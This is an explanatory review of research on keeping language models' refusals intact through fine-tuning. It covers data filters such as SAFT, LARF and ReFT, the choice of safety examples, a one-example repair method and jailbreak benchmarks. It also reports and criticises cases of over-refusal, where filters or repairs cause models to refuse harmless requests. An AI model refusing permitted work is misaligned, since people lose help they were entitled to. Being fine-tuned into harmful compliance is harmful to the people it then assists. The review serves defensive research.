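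The riskiest examples also have a typical form. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) ranked Alpaca examples by their likely effect on the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. The 1,000 riskiest answers averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 in an average thousand, and 872 of them were organized point by point, compared with 276. Li and colleagues suggest that training on long lists makes a model less likely to give the short replies it uses to refuse. In Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions, while the safest were mostly classification and information extraction. One of the risky Dolly examples told a child how to fake a fever to skip school, so these "benign" datasets are not entirely harmless.

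### Scoring an example

Most filters of this kind follow the same steps.

1. Run each training example through a model and save a representation, usually one layer's activations at a chosen token.
2. Do the same for a small set of labelled reference examples, and average them or compute a direction from them.
3. Score each training example by its similarity to the references.
4. Rank the examples, then remove the riskiest or give them less weight in the training loss.

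These representations are not the token embeddings that TA-SFT compares.

Suppose two reference sets contain the same harmful prompts, but the unsafe set pairs them with harmful answers and the safe set with refusals. The average representation is (1, 0) for the unsafe set and (0.6, 0.8) for the safe set. One candidate, a short answer about drug laws, has the representation (0.96, 0.28). Another, a long list of fundraising ideas, has (0.8, −0.6). All four invented vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two equals their dot product.

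| Candidate | Similarity to unsafe | Similarity to safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about drug laws | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| List of fundraising ideas | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The drug-law answer would rank first on similarity to the unsafe reference alone. But it resembles both references, perhaps because they share its subject, and subtracting the similarity to the other reference removes most of this overlap. The fundraising list then scores higher.

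If $\hat r$, $\hat u$ and $\hat s$ are the candidate, unsafe and safe vectors scaled to length 1, the candidate's similarity to the unsafe vector minus its similarity to the safe one equals $\hat r \cdot (\hat u - \hat s)$. Ranking candidates by this difference is therefore the same as ranking them by their similarity to the direction from the safe reference to the unsafe one.

### SAFT: harmful examples as outliers

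*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) addresses data that contains unlabelled, openly harmful examples. Its method, SAFT, assumes that harmful examples lie further from the centre of the data than ordinary ones, and in only a few directions.

SAFT subtracts the average representation from each example's representation, which gives a centred vector $z_i$. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the $k$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the examples vary most. The score is

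$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (z_i \cdot v_j)^2,$$

and SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. Finding the directions requires no labels. Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose $k$ and the threshold.

The SAFT experiments used two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The training data was 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with harmfulness labels. Of these pairs, 10% to 30% were harmful. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2's answers after fine-tuning that a moderation model classified as harmful. Random removal deleted as many examples as SAFT.

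| Harmful share of data | No filter | Random removal | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2 | 32.8 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 39.4 | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| 25% | 39.9 | 37.9 | 28.8 |
| 30% | 40.9 | 37.5 | 29.6 |

Some of the improvement comes from training on less data. When 30% of the data is harmful, removing examples at random accounts for 3.4 of the 11.3 points gained. Helpfulness hardly changed, but Choi and colleagues measured it by how closely the answers resembled reference answers, which is a weak test of skill.

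SAFT was only modestly good at detecting harmful examples, with an AUC of 0.69 when 30% of the data was harmful. The reported precision and recall imply that it removed about 530 of the 900 harmful examples and about 450 of the 2,100 harmless ones, leaving a dataset that was still 18% harmful.

Yet removing every example labelled harmful did no better than SAFT, leaving 32.0% harmful answers compared with SAFT's 29.6%. Removing those examples lowered the rate by only about 9 points from the unfiltered model's 41%. Choi and colleagues infer that some examples labelled benign also weaken the model and that SAFT catches some of them.

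SAFT's main weakness is that the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to harm. In a mixture of code and conversation, it might separate code from conversation. On 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, SAFT lowered the share of harmful answers from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing data at random lowered it to 16.3%, more than half of SAFT's reduction.

### LARF: finding the sensitive layer first

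LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, uses labelled references and chooses the layer by experiment. Li and colleagues wrote 110 harmless prompts with alarming words, using a language model to generate them, and counted how many an aligned model refused. They then made the weights of one layer slightly larger or smaller and counted again. A layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

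where $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals after scaling layer $l$ up and down by the fraction $\alpha$. Layer 13 of Llama-3-8B had the highest value in that model, 370. This corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals if the maximum came from a 10% change, or 74 if it came from a 20% change.

The references are 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. LARF reads the chosen layer's output at the final token of each example and averages the two groups separately. The score of example $i$ is

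$$\text{score}_i = \cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

Li and colleagues used ordinary datasets and added no harmful examples. In their first test, they fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 3.5% before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 39% after training on the riskiest examples and to 18.5% after training on random ones, but fell to 0% after training on the least risky.

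These groups also differ in length, with the least risky answers averaging 48 tokens and the riskiest 349. None of the other rankings in the study used length alone, so it isn't clear how much LARF improves on simply removing long answers.

The second test is closer to normal use. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three task datasets and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table shows the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, first for the random baseline and then for LARF. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest harm rating.

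| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.0 → 22.0 | 14.5 → 10.3 | 37.5 → 31.5 |
| Medical questions | 29.3 → 28.8 | 11.0 → 10.3 | 25.8 → 20.5 |
| Mathematics | 18.8 → 18.0 | 14.5 → 14.5 | 26.3 → 25.5 |

Filtering helped all three models on code but made little difference on mathematics. Task scores stayed within 0.7 points of the random baseline, and the largest loss was 0.5 points. The benefit also varied among larger models fine-tuned on the medical questions. The rate fell from 26.3% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-72B but only from 56.5% to 55.8% for Llama-3-70B.

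### ReFT: comparing prompts with the refusal direction

The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. For $N_h$ harmful prompts $x_i^h$ and $N_b$ harmless prompts $x_i^b$, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i=1}^{N_h} f(x_i^h) - \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} f(x_i^b),$$

where $f(x)$ is one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues cite the earlier finding that changing activations in this way can turn a refusal into a compliant answer or the reverse. The direction therefore affects what the model does.

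Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation*, used this direction to build a filter. Their method, ReFT, scores each example by its prompt alone, using $\cos(f(x), R)$, and removes the whole example if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Ham and colleagues trained their own teacher because existing aligned models did not separate harmful from harmless prompts well enough for their purposes. They used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals from BeaverTails and 5,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They added a penalty to the usual SFT loss that pushed the cosine towards 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. They recomputed $R$ during training from batches of 30 prompts of each kind.

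The teacher then helped to fine-tune a base model on a user's data, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_j^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_j^{\text{student}}).$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the user's $N$ examples, where $\omega_i$ is 0 for examples the filter rejects and 1 for the rest. The second term is computed on $M$ examples from the teacher's own training data and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. Ham and colleagues set $M$ equal to $N$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1.

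Their main test used Llama-3-8B and 1,000 user examples, a mix of school mathematics problems and harmful pairs. For comparison, they gave the base model safety training and then ran ordinary SFT on the unfiltered data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts.

| Harmful share of user data | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 76.7 |
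| ReFT | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

With a 10% harmful share, ReFT was also more accurate than ordinary SFT on the mathematics problems, at 49.0% compared with 39.9%. Most of this gain probably comes from training a base model on the task and safety data together rather than from the filter, because accuracy was still 48.7% when Ham and colleagues switched off both filtering and distillation.

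Filtering explains most of the gain in safety. With neither filtering nor distillation, 14.0% of answers were harmful. Filtering alone lowered this to 0.7%, distillation alone to 8.9%, and both together to 0.5%. The full method gave similar results on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, with 1.3% and 0.6% of answers harmful.

These results are much better than SAFT's, but the test was easier in one respect. The harmful prompts used to train the teacher, contaminate the user data and run the main test were all drawn from BeaverTails, though from non-overlapping subsets. A teacher may do worse on harmful data from another source.

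### Comparisons from 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared five filters, including LARF and their own, DataShield. DataShield computes a compliance direction from 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and scores each training answer by how far it would move the model in that direction. GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring compare gradients, the changes in the weights that an example would cause. SEAL trains a separate ranking model.

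Each filter removed 20% of 10,000 examples before fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier.

| Filter | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| No filter | 61.8 | 80.5 | 61.8 |
| GradSafe | 58.3 | 78.8 | 59.8 |
| Bi-Anchoring | 52.0 | 71.5 | 60.3 |
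| SEAL | 42.5 | 53.8 | 43.8 |
| LARF | 39.5 | 50.3 | 34.8 |
| DataShield | 32.5 | 47.0 | 26.8 |

Even the best filter left the attack success rate at about three to four times its original level. Li and colleagues concede that filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage. The team that developed the winning method ran the comparison, which has no random-removal baseline or task scores.

A content classifier sometimes found risky examples about as well as LARF did. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 reached 82.5%, compared with 81.5% for LARF's riskiest 1,000. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the rate was 41% with Llama Guard's selection and 83% with LARF's. Running a content classifier first takes little compute, but it can't replace the other methods.

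Reddy and colleagues showed that gradient methods can scale much further. They scored 939,343 instruction examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors by computing gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, this lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak method, by up to 22% compared with training on all the data. The filter did better than an earlier gradient filter and a language model acting as judge, and it largely preserved general ability.

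Neither of these comparisons includes SAFT or ReFT, so they do not rank the three methods described in detail here.

### Choosing the layer and the threshold

Several studies favour the middle layers. SAFT detected harmful examples best around layer 15 of Llama-2-7B. LARF chose layer 13 for both Llama-3 models and layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. DataShield used a different test and chose layers 14 and 19, respectively. Its choices may be one higher only because the two papers number layers differently.

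The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. Ham and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each layer and found that accuracy in classifying prompts varied from 82% to 97% between layers 8 and 11 of Gemma-2-9B's chat version. In Qwen2-7B's chat version, it stayed between 97% and 99% from layer 13 to layer 20. In another test, the same Gemma model reached only 80%, so a developer should check the chosen layer on prompts from the dataset being screened.

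Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Removing a fixed 20% of examples is simple, but it discards a fifth of a clean dataset and leaves too much harmful data in a badly contaminated one. If 3,000 of 10,000 examples are harmful, at least 1,000 of them remain. A fixed score cutoff avoids this, but the scale of the scores varies between models. The best cosine thresholds for three ordinary aligned models were 0.035, 0.06 and 0.24. ReFT can use 0.9 because its teacher is trained to push the scores of harmful and harmless examples far apart.

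Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the threshold to the data in *GradShield*. They report attack success rates below 6% across different amounts of harmful data, with task performance preserved. With any method, stricter filtering discards more data. Choi and colleagues could lower SAFT's rate of harmful answers to 26.3% by tightening the threshold, but this discarded more than half of the examples.

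### Useful examples that a filter removes

ReFT's teacher rejected 2.3% of harmless mathematics problems and 0.1% of harmless news items. On AlpacaEval's general prompts, which are more like what people ask an assistant, it rejected 23%. From a dataset of 900 such prompts and 100 harmful ones, it would discard about 207 useful examples along with nearly all the harmful ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, it would discard about 227 useful examples to catch those 10.

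Ham and colleagues do not say which harmless prompts the teacher rejected. If those prompts were mainly about medicine, crime or computer security, the filter could remove examples that a medical or security product needs. Overall accuracy might hardly change, so it is worth testing sensitive subjects separately and reading a sample of the rejected examples.

Because ReFT uses only prompts, it also can't distinguish a harmful answer from a good refusal. It would remove most safety examples already mixed into the training data, so developers should add them after filtering. LARF and DataShield also use the answer, so they probably give refusals low risk scores. But they tend to penalise long, open-ended answers, and the coding, medical and mathematics tests for LARF would not show whether a model had become worse at brainstorming or giving detailed advice.

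### Dependence on an aligned model

These methods work best when the model supplying the representations already distinguishes harmful requests well. Ham and colleagues used the refusal direction to classify prompts, with 82% accuracy in the base version of Llama-3-8B, 94% in its chat version and 99.8% in their trained teacher model.

Small differences in accuracy matter because the missed examples go into training. When Ham and colleagues used Llama-3-8B's chat version as both teacher and student, 13.9% of its answers were harmful after fine-tuning, compared with 18.7% before. With Llama Guard 3 as the teacher and the base model as the student, the figure was 7.4%. The specially trained teacher reduced this to 0.5% but needed 10,000 training examples of its own. ReFT therefore saves little labelling unless a company can reuse the teacher for many customers' datasets.

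A dataset screened with one model may still be unsafe for another. Reddy and colleagues found that gradient comparisons did not always transfer between models. A separate method from July 2026, also called *DataShield* (2026), combines risk estimates from several aligned models to try to make the same filtered dataset suitable for models with different designs and tokenizers. A developer with only one aligned model can still screen data for that model, but should repeat the screening before training a different model on the data.

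## Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Removing risky examples from the task data reduces the damage from fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Developers can also protect a model by adding safety examples to its original safety training, to the task data, or to a short extra round of training after the task fine-tuning. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried each of these with one to several thousand safety examples. The number varied largely because the models had already received different amounts of safety training.

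### Before: choosing the original safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some safety examples produce more durable refusals than others. Companies rarely publish the safety data behind their chat models, so the researchers trained their own from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, released in 2023. Their safety data consisted of 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with answers from Llama-2's chat version. They trained each model on some or all of this data mixed with 52,000 general conversations, then fine-tuned it on another dataset.

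To measure similarity, they ran every safety example and every task example through a chat model without safety training and saved the last layer's activations at the final token of the answer. A safety example's score is its average cosine similarity to the $m$ task examples:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat r_s \cdot \hat r_{t_j} = \hat r_s \cdot \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat r_{t_j}\right),$$

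where $\hat r_s$ and $\hat r_{t_j}$ are the two representations scaled to length 1. The bracket is the same for every safety example, so the method in effect compares each one with the average direction of the task data. This is cheap, but it can miss a partial overlap. Suppose half the task data points along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1). A safety example at (1, 0) matches half the task data exactly but scores only 0.5, while one at (0.71, 0.71) matches none of it exactly and scores 0.71.

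The researchers built sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples by taking those with the highest scores, those with the lowest scores, or a random sample. The whole collection has only 7,774 examples, so the high and low sets of 5,000 share 2,226 and differ less than you might expect from their names.

Hsiung and colleagues used four datasets for the later fine-tuning. Two were large and benign: Alpaca and SAMSum, which has 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The third had 100 harmful prompts with harmful answers. The fourth had 100 Alpaca examples that ask for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. These requests are innocent, but the researchers count them as a harmful task because fine-tuning on similar examples had raised the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 0% to 56%. The score is the percentage of a model's answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, that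 a moderation classifier judged unsafe.

The table gives the rounded scores. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for high-similarity, random and low-similarity safety data, in that order.

| Later fine-tuning | 7B, 1,000 examples | 7B, 5,000 | 7B, all | 13B, 1,000 examples | 13B, 5,000 | 13B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 / 22 / 21 | 7 / 7 / 7 | 3 | 30 / 29 / 25 | 17 / 11 / 10 | 9 |
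| Lists | 78 / 77 / 77 | 74 / 73 / 72 | 70 | 79 / 74 / 71 | 70 / 70 / 67 | 68 |
| Harmful pairs | 77 / 76 / 76 | 67 / 67 / 70 | 64 | 89 / 84 / 78 | 81 / 78 / 76 | 73 |
| Alpaca | 48 / 56 / 45 | 45 / 41 / 40 | 32 | 56 / 59 / 50 | 53 / 53 / 49 | 38 |
| SAMSum | 55 / 49 / 48 | 39 / 37 / 36 | 30 | 86 / 80 / 77 | 80 / 76 / 70 | 53 |

After fine-tuning, low similarity beat high similarity in every comparison here except the one using the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples and harmful pairs. Including three smaller or newer models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-0.6B), low similarity won in 35 of 36 comparisons.

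The researchers report a benefit of "up to 10.33%", meaning percentage points. This is the difference between the 13B model's scores on SAMSum with 5,000 safety examples, 80.33% and 70.00%, which is a relative reduction of 13%. Some of their other gaps are larger; for example, Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000 safety examples, scored 88% and 68% after the same task.

The benefit of low similarity is usually smaller, averaging 4.8 points over high similarity and 3.1 over random selection across the two Llama models. The comparison with random selection matters more in practice, since few developers would choose high-similarity data on purpose. The scores appear to be percentages of 300 prompts, which would give each a margin of error of about five points. The consistency across comparisons is therefore better evidence than any single gap. Some of the 13B model's advantage existed before the later fine-tuning,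 when the versions with 5,000 examples scored 17% and 10%.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After training on Alpaca, the 7B model scored 32% with all the safety data, 40% with the 5,000 least similar examples and 45% with the 1,000 least similar (lower is better). Choosing the least similar examples therefore makes sense only when the number of safety examples is limited.

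### Why dissimilar examples might last longer

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar safety and task examples use the same parts of the network, so training on the task overwrites the weights that produce refusals. The model's output layer offers a simple illustration. It multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Suppose the model takes one training step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a task token whose hidden state is $h_{\text{task}}$. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the step changes the token scores of a safety example by

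$$\Delta z_{\text{safe}} = \eta\,(h_{\text{task}} \cdot h_{\text{safe}})\,(y - p).$$

If the two hidden states are perpendicular, the step does not change the safety example's scores. If they point the same way, what the model learns from the task, such as how to begin a list, carries over to the harmful prompt.

This would explain why a model keeps refusing the dissimilar prompts it trained on, but not why it also refuses more of the test prompts, which are the same whichever safety examples the researchers chose. Low-similarity examples may also differ in length or subject, and the study doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of similarity.

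The researchers tested their explanation by tracking the 7B model with 1,000 safety examples as it trained on harmful pairs. After 15 steps, the high-similarity version scored 83% and the low-similarity version 78%. But in the main results for the same task, the two finished within half a point of each other, so low similarity may only delay the damage from openly harmful data.

### During: mixing refusals into the task data

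Adding safety examples to the task data helped more than choosing the original safety examples carefully. When Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3% of the Alpaca data, the score of the 7B model with 5,000 low-similarity examples fell from 40% to 17%. The high-similarity version fell from 45% to 28%, so the choice of original examples still made a difference. Another defence puts a secret phrase in the safety examples so that the model associates it with refusing. The provider then adds the phrase to prompts when the model is in use. When these examples made up only 1% of the data, the low-similarity version scored 6%.

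These experiments do not show which safety examples to mix in. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, chose examples from the 2,483 in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset by the behaviour they show and the kinds of harm they cover.

1. A language model assigned each example to one or more categories of harm.
2. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and refusals, sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it.
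3. The researchers kept only refusals of harmful requests.
4. They drew equal numbers at random from each category.

Step 3 removes some examples that could do damage. In one, the response to a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies warned that robbery is illegal. WildGuard classified this as refusing a harmless request. In a pilot test with 50 examples of each type, examples of refusing harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most.

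The main experiment added the selected examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture. The table compares this selection method with random selection from the same dataset. The harm score, from 0 to 4, comes from Bianchi and colleagues' scoring model. The attack success rate is measured on disguised harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a large safety test.

| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
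|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.74% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples. A straight line between the random results suggests that, on both measures, it would take about 205 random examples to match 150 selected ones. With 350 or more examples, the difference in harm scores was within the reported uncertainty. Spreading random examples evenly over the categories, without filtering for refusals, gave 1.32 at 150 examples, so covering the categories evenly and filtering for refusals each seem to contribute about half the gain at that size.

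Pham and colleagues claim a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% from only 0.05% more data. The 41% appears to come from 100 examples chosen by a related method, which lowered the harm score from 2.37 without safety data to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, ten times the claimed 0.05%, and 100 randomly chosen examples already lowered the score by 22%. The related method also did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, so its best result may be partly due to luck.

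*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a longer version of the same study, reports that over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, whether selected or drawn at random. Going from 500 to 1,000 selected examples lowered the harm score by only 0.08. Preferring refusals may also strengthen the stock openings that Kim and Kim linked to over-refusal, so it would be worth testing answers that explain the problem without opening with an apology, while keeping the same spread over categories.

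A developer who lacks example refusals can produce them cheaply. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite unsafe BeaverTails answers as about 3,000 refusals for roughly $0.70. At every size they tested, the refusals led to fewer successful attacks than random safe answers from BeaverTails.

### After: repairing the finished model

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers may not control the data they upload. *Safety at One Shot* addresses this case by briefly training the fine-tuned model on one safety example.

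The study had 256 candidates, made up of harmful prompts from 11 categories and general ones, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B's chat version. To choose among them, it set up two nested problems. The inner one trains the damaged model on a selected example. The outer one looks for the selection $w$ that minimises, apart from a regularising term,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\, \text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_w) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{task}}\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}} \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

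Here $\pi_0$ is the original aligned model, $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model, $\pi_w$ is the repaired model, and KL measures how much two models' answer probabilities differ. The repaired model should therefore respond to harmful prompts as the original did and to task prompts as the fine-tuned model does. The search needs harmful prompts, task data and both models, so the method as a whole uses much more than one example.

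In the winning example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the answer is a one-line refusal with advice to follow security guidelines. Training on it took ten passes, with one update per pass. The table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, as judged by a classifier, for the five models tested.

| Aligned model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
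| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1's repair used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. *Safety at One Shot* reports similar results after 1,000 harmful examples. The repair worked even when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

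Repair barely reduced task performance. The study tested models fine-tuned on database queries, school mathematics and chat summaries, with and without added harmful examples, and the largest loss in its main results was 0.3 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-2-7B went from 45.78% to 45.76% and GPT-4.1 from 86.40% to 86.38%. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, changed by 0.01 out of 10.

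None of these tests contains many harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they can't rule out over-refusal. There is some reason to suspect it, because three of the five models ended up with a lower attack success rate than before the damage, so the repair did more than restore their old behaviour. Using more than a few safety examples also reduced task performance while adding little safety.

The choice of example mattered less than one might expect from the elaborate search for it. On Llama-2-7B, the worst candidate reported, a refusal to write malware, still lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 16%. Refusals of three very general requests, such as how to cause damage, lowered it to 0.3% or less. An example from another dataset, which answered "Tell me something bad" by claiming not to understand, lowered the rate to zero on both Llama models. That example contains almost no information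 about which requests are harmful, so the models must have relied on something learned in earlier training.

### The low-rank gradient argument

*Safety at One Shot* explains its result through the gradient, the direction in which one example pushes the weights. For a single weight matrix, the gradient $G$ is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

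Each part $u_i v_i^\top$ is a direction of change, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The cumulative energy ratio (CER) is the share of the total squared strength in the $k$ strongest directions. The top 20 directions accounted for 86% of the total in Llama-2-7B and 92% to 95% in the other three open models, although these matrices have thousands of possible directions. The argument is that one example can cover the directions responsible for safety if there are so few of them.

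Some of this concentration comes from the length of the examples rather than their safety content. In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over the example's tokens, $G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at its output. Each term adds at most one direction, so the gradient of a 40-token example has at most 40 directions, whether the example refuses a harmful request or gives a recipe. The study's published ratios cover only safety examples, so they don't show whether gradients from refusals are more concentrated than gradients from harmless examples of the same length.

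The study also compared the directions from one general refusal with those from the average gradient of the whole candidate set. On a scale where 1 means one set of directions contains the other, the overlap was 0.85 for Llama-2-7B and up to 0.94 for Qwen. This is a more direct test of whether one refusal can replace many. But the average gradient of 256 examples can cover many directions, which makes a high overlap easier to reach, and the comparison again lacks harmless examples.

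The best evidence that a small change to the weights can bring back refusals comes from editing the model directly. Instead of training on the example, the study added only the top $k$ directions of the example's gradient to the damaged weights, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. About 20 directions were enough to restore the original level of safety. The size of the change also mattered. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the model still gave many harmful answers, and with $\alpha$ above 1.2, it began to refuse harmless requests.

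A theorem in the study shows that the number of training steps needn't grow with the size of the model. If the loss curves sharply in only about $r$ directions and its gradient stays large until the loss nears its minimum, the number of steps grows with $r$ instead. Consistent with this, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten passes. The theorem covers how quickly a model learns the one refusal, but it doesn't explain why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests.

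### Recovering a refusal and learning one

The most likely reason is that the model had already learned to refuse those requests. Before harmful fine-tuning, all five models gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of the HEx-PHI prompts, and the fine-tuning may have suppressed what they had learned without erasing it. Zhang and colleagues' work on screening supports this, since the model they studied still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently after fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. One example could then be enough to make the model refuse again, while the earlier training determines which requests it refuses.

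A base model has much less refusal behavior to recover than a chat model. After Hsiung and colleagues trained base Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples, it still gave unsafe answers to 7% of HEx-PHI prompts. The chat version gave none after its refusals were damaged and then repaired with one example. The two studies used different judges and training methods, but the gap between 5,000 examples and one is too large to attribute to those differences alone.

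*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* allows a closer comparison because it used the same number of safety examples for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. With 50 random examples mixed into the task data, the base version had a harm score of 2.09 and the instruction-tuned version 1.28. With 100, the scores fell to 1.80 and 0.83. With 100 carefully selected examples, the base version still scored 1.57, worse than the instruction-tuned version with 50 random ones. The study doesn't report scores for these two models without safety examples, so the instruction-tuned version may have kept some of its refusals even without them.

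The same distinction applies to the main results of Pham and colleagues. They present their method as a way to stop models from forgetting safe behaviour, but they appear to have trained the base version of Llama-2-7B. If so, their results show how a model first learns to refuse, and an aligned model may need fewer examples to keep refusing.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model only on helpful answers and then apply the same one-example repair. Base models refuse some harmful requests, so the repair might have an effect. The test would also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to detect whether the model had begun refusing everything.

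### Choosing by what the developer controls

A company that trains its own model controls the original safety data and should generally use all of it that passes quality checks. If it can use only part, and knows what customers will fine-tune on, choosing examples unlike that data may help by a few points. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because examples unlike one customer's data may closely resemble another's. Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping the safety data private, so that attackers can't pick task data to match it.

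They suggest that a provider with several aligned models compare a customer's data with each model's safety data and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. Their experiments varied the safety data for one model at a time, so it isn't clear that similarity would outweigh the other differences between models.

Developers who fine-tune someone else's aligned model usually control only the task data. For a dataset of about 20,000 examples, a sensible starting range is 100 to 250 refusals covering the main kinds of harm, though an aligned model may need fewer. With much more safety data, careful selection helps little and over-refusal becomes the greater risk.

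Someone who receives only the finished model can try the one-example repair if they can train its weights or use a fine-tuning service. The repair should come after any other fine-tuning, which could undo it. The model's earlier safety training limits how well the repair works, as Mistral-7B's remaining 16% shows. If the model never learned to refuse, its developer should plan for hundreds of safety examples and find the right number with a dose curve. In either case, the developer should test the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, both before and after the extra training.

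## Testing against harmful prompts

A model can look very safe on one test and fairly unsafe on another. Kim and Kim trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on reasons alone, and it gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in AdvBench, 8% in JailbreakBench, 17% in WildJailbreak, 25% in HarmBench and 29% in SORRY-Bench. Results also depend on the judge. On the same prompts, one of their Mistral-7B models failed 8% of the time with one judge and 1% with another.

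### Four tests in order

1. **Plain harmful prompts** show whether the model declines when the request is obvious.
2. **Reworded harmful prompts** show whether it still declines when someone disguises the request.
3. **Harmless prompts that look harmful** show how much useful help the model now withholds.
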